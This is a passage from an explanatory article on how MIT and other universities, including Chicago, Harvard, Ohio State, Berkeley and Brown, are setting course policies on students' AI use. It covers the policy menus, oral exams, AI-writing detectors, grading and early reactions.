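MIT's advanced software engineering class is one of the committee's examples of augmentation. Students have one term for their projects, which used to be small and somewhat unrealistic. With AI coding tools, they can now build software that is nearly good enough to release, and they have time to compare designs and see how each works in practice. Another instructor gave AI coaches to students training as mediators. The students found practising with the AI less awkward than practising in front of other people, so they practised more and, according to the instructor, improved. Both examples are encouraging, but neither comes from a controlled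 comparison.

The same use of AI can be acceptable in one course but not in another. A student who has AI write her code is missing the point of a first programming course, but perhaps not of a course on designing large systems. The committee asks whether most students still need to be able to write complex programs by hand. Instructors can't answer that from the slogan, so they also need a way to decide what each course is for.

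The committee recommends "backward design", an established method of planning courses. The instructor starts with what students should know, be able to do and value by the end. She then works out what would show that students have met these goals, and chooses assignments that help them do so. She decides whether AI would help only after these steps.

Suppose a statistics instructor wants students to choose the right test for a data set and notice when its assumptions fail. She can let AI do the calculations, but at some point she has to watch students choose a test and defend the choice without help. If she wants them to derive the formula behind the test, they have to derive it themselves. The committee expects most MIT classes to need a careful review of this kind and admits it will take instructors a lot of time.

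### Exams, conversations and group work

MIT has long used problem sets, essays, take-home exams and projects to give students practice and to find out what they have learned. AI makes this work much less useful for either purpose. Many instructors have responded by giving more weight to exams or having students write and code in class.

The committee sees two problems with basing grades mostly on timed exams. Students have less incentive to spend hours on difficult problem sets that count for little, and they can't think about anything for long in a timed exam. The committee also worries that an MIT degree would come to stand for doing well in exams instead of solving hard problems independently.

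High-stakes exams alone don't seem to be enough to make students do their problem sets honestly. A student who will have to sit an exam on her own arguably has a good reason to do so, but the Chinese pupils faced entrance exams that would decide their schools and universities, and most of those who had used AI for more than five months still rushed their homework.

The committee prefers oral exams, portfolios that students build up over a semester, and assignments that students do at home and then discuss in class. These let a student work on something for days, but then require her to explain it without help. The conversation could also reveal an illusion of learning while there is still time to fix it. The drawback is that these assessments take more time and staff. In a class of 300, examiners would need 100 hours to give everyone a 20-minute oral exam. The committee gives no such estimate,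 but it expects to need more teaching assistants and class time, and asks whether MIT should limit class sizes.

Other recommendations address students' isolation. The committee wants every subject to include regular work with other people, and sitting quietly in a lecture doesn't count. Instructors could run problem-solving sessions with a teaching assistant, grade students on participation in discussions, or assign group projects with weekly check-ins. The committee has little data on how far AI has displaced study groups. Working together may have other advantages, too. In Sierra Leone, pupils who used a chatbot in pairs during lessons seldom pressed it for answers.

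The committee also wants to protect and expand MIT's undergraduate research programme, in which 93% of undergraduates take part. Some instructors said they were considering using AI agents for this work instead of students. Agents might well be faster and cheaper, but the committee points out that the programme exists to train students.

### Four policies for courses

Rules on AI differ between MIT courses, and students told the committee they often found them confusing. The committee therefore wants instructors in every course to choose a clear policy from a common menu and display it prominently. They could apply one option to the whole course or choose a different one for each assignment.

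| Policy | What it means for students | Where the committee thinks it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | They may use AI for anything | Courses assessed mainly in class without AI, or very ambitious projects |
| Limited | They may use AI for explanations, ideas, editing and debugging, but not for substantial parts of a solution | Courses in which solving problems independently is central |
| Required | They must use AI in a specified way | Assignments that teach people to work with AI or judge its output |
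| Prohibited | They may not use AI at all | No recommended use |

The committee also wants each policy to include a reason. An instructor who prohibits AI, for example, should explain that it would deprive students of practice they need for the exam and later courses, not just call it cheating. The committee thinks students will follow a rule more willingly if they believe doing the work benefits them. This seems sensible, though the chess students who kept clicking for advice reportedly knew it was bad for them.

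The committee calls policing AI use outside class "essentially impossible", so the fourth option, a total ban, may leave many violations undetected and lead to false accusations. The second option, which the committee expects to suit many courses, has much the same weakness. It allows students to ask a chatbot to explain a concept but not to paste in the whole problem, and an instructor can't see which they did at home. The committee also found that people disagree about what counts as "support". Some think even having AI write an outline goes too far.

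Unrestricted use can also be unfair to students who can't afford the best tools. The most expensive AI subscriptions cost about $200 a month, and the committee says some students can use them to finish substantial projects overnight. MIT gives each person up to $30 of credit a month on its own platform, Parley. Some users told the committee this was too little, and the committee recommends more credit for courses that depend heavily on AI.

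### Detectors and grades

The committee advises against relying on software meant to detect AI writing for enforcement. Some detectors are reasonably accurate when AI wrote the whole text, but they are likely to miss a student who used AI for an outline or to edit one section. Students can also run their text through "humanizers", programs that remove the signs detectors rely on, and the committee expects an arms race that would help no one.

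False accusations are the more serious objection. Detectors may mistake writing by neurodivergent students or non-native English speakers for AI text. If 200 students each wrote five essays honestly, even a 1% error rate would put about ten essays under suspicion. MIT's Committee on Discipline does not accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence.

The committee would rather see how students work. Students could write early drafts by hand in class, meet deadlines throughout a project, or hand in their document's version history. That history might show that a student took a few minutes to finish work that normally takes hours. This is better evidence than a detector's score, though a student could still copy out a chatbot's text slowly. For exams, the committee prefers a supervised room to "lockdown" browsers, which block other programs during a test. It found current versions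 unreliable and too much like surveillance.

The committee opposes any limit on the number of top grades because competing for scarce As would give students even more reason to let AI do their work. Harvard will cap As for undergraduates starting in fall 2027 because of broader concerns about grade inflation, according to Higher Ed Dive.

The committee's argument is strongest for courses graded on homework. If most of the grade came from supervised exams, a student who copied her homework would probably lose marks, and a cap wouldn't change that. The committee also thought many of the incentives to cheat with AI would disappear if MIT had no grades. That may be too hopeful, since many people in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot used AI against instructions even though they weren't being graded.

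### What MIT had done by December

Almost all of this makes more work for instructors. The committee acknowledges that many already feel overworked, especially in the large classes that most urgently need to change, and that MIT's Teaching and Learning Lab has no spare capacity. Instructors also complained that even small curriculum changes take a long time to get approved.

The committee therefore asked MIT for a pilot fund that would give instructors teaching assistants, summer support or AI credits, including for courses that deliberately avoid AI. It also proposed specialist staff to help instructors redesign their courses, and a standing committee to follow changes in AI and in the evidence and revise MIT's policies. The members expected to have made mistakes, and wrote that course corrections, "perhaps even major ones", were inevitable.

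MIT began with voluntary measures. On August 25, Levy (2026), in *AI use policy and resources for instructors*, told instructors that there would again be no Institute-wide requirements for AI policies in fall 2026. They could use the four-option menu and try an experimental tool by Eric Klopfer, one of the committee's chairs, that helps instructors choose a policy for each assignment and works with or without AI. MIT scheduled two discussion sessions on course policies, and the committee was to present its report to the faculty on September 16.

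On the day of Levy's letter, Kornbluth listed "ensuring that every class has an AI use policy" among the changes MIT needed, and said MIT was developing guidance and pilot funding. Her colleagues promised details of new structures "in the weeks ahead". MIT has also set up an AI Community Hub, with Klopfer as a faculty director. The hub's page, MIT's *Education and Research*, links to resources and lists seminars, policy templates and seed support for redesigning courses among the things the hub "will support". As of early December 2026, MIT does not seem to have announced the standing committee or the pilot fund. The most likely change for students so far is a clearer paragraph in the syllabus, if their instructor chose to write one.

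### What Chicago banned

News outlets variously reported that the University of Chicago had banned AI, laptops, or both. These reports are hard to reconcile unless one distinguishes the undergraduate college from the law school.

The wider ban, in the college, covers the Social Sciences Core, a set of required courses. Jenny Trinitapoli, who heads the college's social sciences division, banned both AI and classroom devices in those courses in a memo over the summer, according to *Not Everything Needs to Be Accelerated*, Barb's interview with her in the student newspaper. ThePrint's *UChicago bans AI, laptops and phones in core social science courses* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't apply to graduate courses, and quotes the memo's aim of teaching students to read, write and think "without dependence on AI". Gable's *The Value of the Humanities Is the Human*, in the same newspaper, reports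 that the humanities Core has also had to adapt to technology bans.

*Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era*, a July 2026 memo from the University of Chicago Law School, prohibits laptops, tablets and phones in first-year core classes as a pilot for 2026–27, with a few exceptions, such as for designated note-takers and students with disabilities. Exams take place in class without internet access. The school says it isn't trying to prevent all use of AI, and it approves of students asking a chatbot to clarify background concepts or generate practice problems. The headline of the Law Society of Ireland's *Chicago U law school bans AI use in classes* therefore misdescribes the ban, though the article's first sentence correctly mentions only phones and laptops.

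First-year students at the University of Chicago Law School learn to use AI in their research and writing course. They write without it throughout the year, and separately use it for research, revision and preparing oral arguments. Instructors then review both the writing and the use of AI with them. Like the MIT committee, the school worries that supervised writing in class would replace the sustained effort of a long paper. It kept the long research paper and now requires students to answer a professor's questions about it in person, starting with those who entered their second year in 2026. MIT's committee recommends something similar, but the law school has made it a condition of the degree.

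Neither policy covers the whole university. The University of Chicago (2026) offers instructors sample statements for their syllabuses, including one that allows AI on all assignments without citation. Everyone at the university has access to Anthropic's Claude. In November, Palmer (2026) reported in *New in AI* that Chicago was creating a space to help students develop and express their own ideas, with and without AI.

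### Ohio State, Harvard, Berkeley and Brown

Ohio State has gone furthest in requiring students to learn about AI. Every undergraduate from the class of 2029 onwards is supposed to graduate "AI fluent", meaning able to apply AI in their own field. According to Ohio State's *AI Fluency*, all undergraduates learn the basics in a required seminar, and the university has added AI workshops to its first-year programme. Students in any major can also take a separate course on generative AI. In January, Ohio State (2026) announced that its colleges had planned how students would build these skills within each major.

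The MIT committee also wants students to learn to use AI well, partly because only a quarter of undergraduates told The Tech that MIT was preparing them to use it professionally. The committee counts knowing when not to use AI as part of using it well, and suggests that MIT might offer both "AI Light" and "AI Heavy" routes through the curriculum. Ohio State's programme mainly addresses the worry that graduates will lack AI skills. It does less to address the worry that they will never acquire older skills, unless its instructors also set work that students must do alone.

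Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education requires instructors to post their AI policies on their course websites, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard AI Debate Heats Up* (2026). MIT's committee only recommends this. The college has added a compulsory AI module to its first-year writing course and offers access to Claude. In September its dean, David Deming, wrote to students in favour of "actively encouraging AI usage where it can deepen learning". Deming suggested moving away from take-home exams and accepting AI in writing-based courses. Like the MIT committee, he dislikes AI detectors, because they damage trust between instructors and students.

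The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, is much stricter than Chicago's. TechSpot reports that its students may not use AI at any stage of their coursework or exams, from working out ideas to the final edit. The Dallas Express describes an exception for courses designed to teach AI fluency, where instructors must give written notice and students must disclose how they used AI. The ban applies only to the law school. In 2025 the Berkeley campus sent all its faculty three sample policies, for courses that require AI, ban it or allow some use, according to Fortune (2025). The law school's rule is clear, but for work done at home it faces the same enforcement problem that led MIT's committee to warn against total bans.

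Brown has moved more slowly and has left open whether to adopt a baseline policy for the whole university, an idea close to the uniform rule that MIT's committee rejected. Its provost set up a committee in March 2025 and published the committee's report, *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), in July. An expanded committee was to draft policy templates over the summer, and students and staff were to discuss the baseline policy in the fall. Brown plans to carry out the recommendations in three phases, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026).

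School systems have a stronger case for uniform limits, because young children have had little time to acquire the skills AI can replace. New York City has restricted AI for younger pupils, according to the Times article about MIT.

Instructors' own rules are becoming more specific. Chirikov analysed more than 31,000 syllabuses from a large Texas university between 2021 and 2025 in a working paper, and Briefly's *Faculty Moving Away From Outright Bans on AI, Study Finds* summarises the results. Of the policies that mentioned drafting or revising, 79% prohibited using AI for that work. The figure was 65% for reasoning and problem-solving, 20% for coding and other technical work, and 17% for editing or proofreading. By fall 2025, 11% of syllabuses referred to AI as a tool for learning, up from almost none. Many of these instructors were already varying their rules by task, as MIT's committee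 now advises.

### Reactions

Several early readers liked the MIT report. Cutts, an MIT graduate, called it "tight, well-written" and expected it to become important for understanding how universities respond to AI. LernerPython's *MIT just called for an educational revolution* (2026), written by a programming teacher, agreed that students may use AI if they specify how they used it, and welcomed the report's emphasis on human contact.

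Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, was more sceptical in a comment on August 29. He thinks MIT has two problems: keeping what it teaches relevant, and staying exclusive when people can learn more easily elsewhere. He thinks these problems explain why the committee emphasised laboratories, campus life and personal experience so heavily. He called the recommendations the right ones but added, "I don't think we need an MIT to do this."

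Downes is right that little in the report would work only at MIT. Any college can explain its AI rules, stop using detectors or ask students to discuss their essays. But the expensive recommendations, such as oral exams, would be much harder for a college with large classes and few teaching assistants, and its students may most need someone to check whether they have understood. If the committee's ideas work, wealthy universities will probably be able to use more of them.

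Other critics think universities are giving in to AI. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown, told Carapezza, "We cannot choose to become idiots." In an essay in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, Anastasia Berg, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, attacked what she called the Ivy League's "surrender to AI." According to Harvard Magazine, Berg objected to comments by Deming and by Dartmouth's president that treated AI's effect on learning as inevitable. She was criticizing Harvard and Dartmouth, not the MIT committee.

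In the Harvard student newspaper's 2026 survey of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, two-thirds of the 463 respondents said AI had had a negative effect on their classes, up from 42% a year earlier. Nearly 90% had received work that they knew or suspected came from AI. In a separate survey that spring, over a third of students admitted using AI in ways that broke a course's rules. Respondents may not be typical, but the students' answers suggest that a written policy isn't enough to make students comply.

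Students seem to want clear rules more than strict ones. Half of the undergraduates in The Tech's survey thought individual instructors and departments should make decisions about AI in coursework, which is roughly what the committee proposes. Some students asked the committee why they should come to class if the lecture was AI-generated, and most of the students The Tech polled were uncomfortable with AI teaching assistants. The committee therefore advises instructors to tell students when they use AI for teaching materials or grading. It also suggests letting students use AI graders for feedback on drafts, instead of having the graders decide final grades.

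The Korea Times' editorial *Good call, University of Chicago* (2026) supports Chicago's ban and cites the 2025 brain-activity study by MIT researchers and others as showing a reduction in critical thinking. That study did not test critical thinking. The exam results from Turkey would have supported the editorial better.

### Whether the policies help students learn

Most of these policies are too new to judge by their results. Chicago's bans began in fall 2026, Harvard's cap on As starts a year later, and the first students covered by Ohio State's requirement graduate in 2029. The MIT committee cites no trial of its menu or of oral exams. Chirikov's study records what instructors permit, so it can't show whether their students learned more.

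The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on single tasks. In Turkey, hints worked better than finished answers. At Nottingham, written advice on using ChatGPT for learning changed what students asked but didn't raise their exam scores, which suggests that a better-worded syllabus may not solve the problem.

A university could test its own policies fairly cheaply by randomly assigning some sections of a large course to limited AI use and others to unrestricted use, then giving everyone the same supervised exam. Chicago's law school can't make that comparison this year because it applied the device ban to every first-year section. It can compare results with earlier years, but both the students and the AI tools will have changed.

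MIT is in a better position to compare policies because its instructors will choose different ones, though those who choose a strict policy may also teach differently. The committee wants MIT to thoroughly evaluate experiments with the curriculum. But the measures it suggests tracking across campus (AI use, campus engagement, student satisfaction and feedback from graduates) would not show what students can do without AI.
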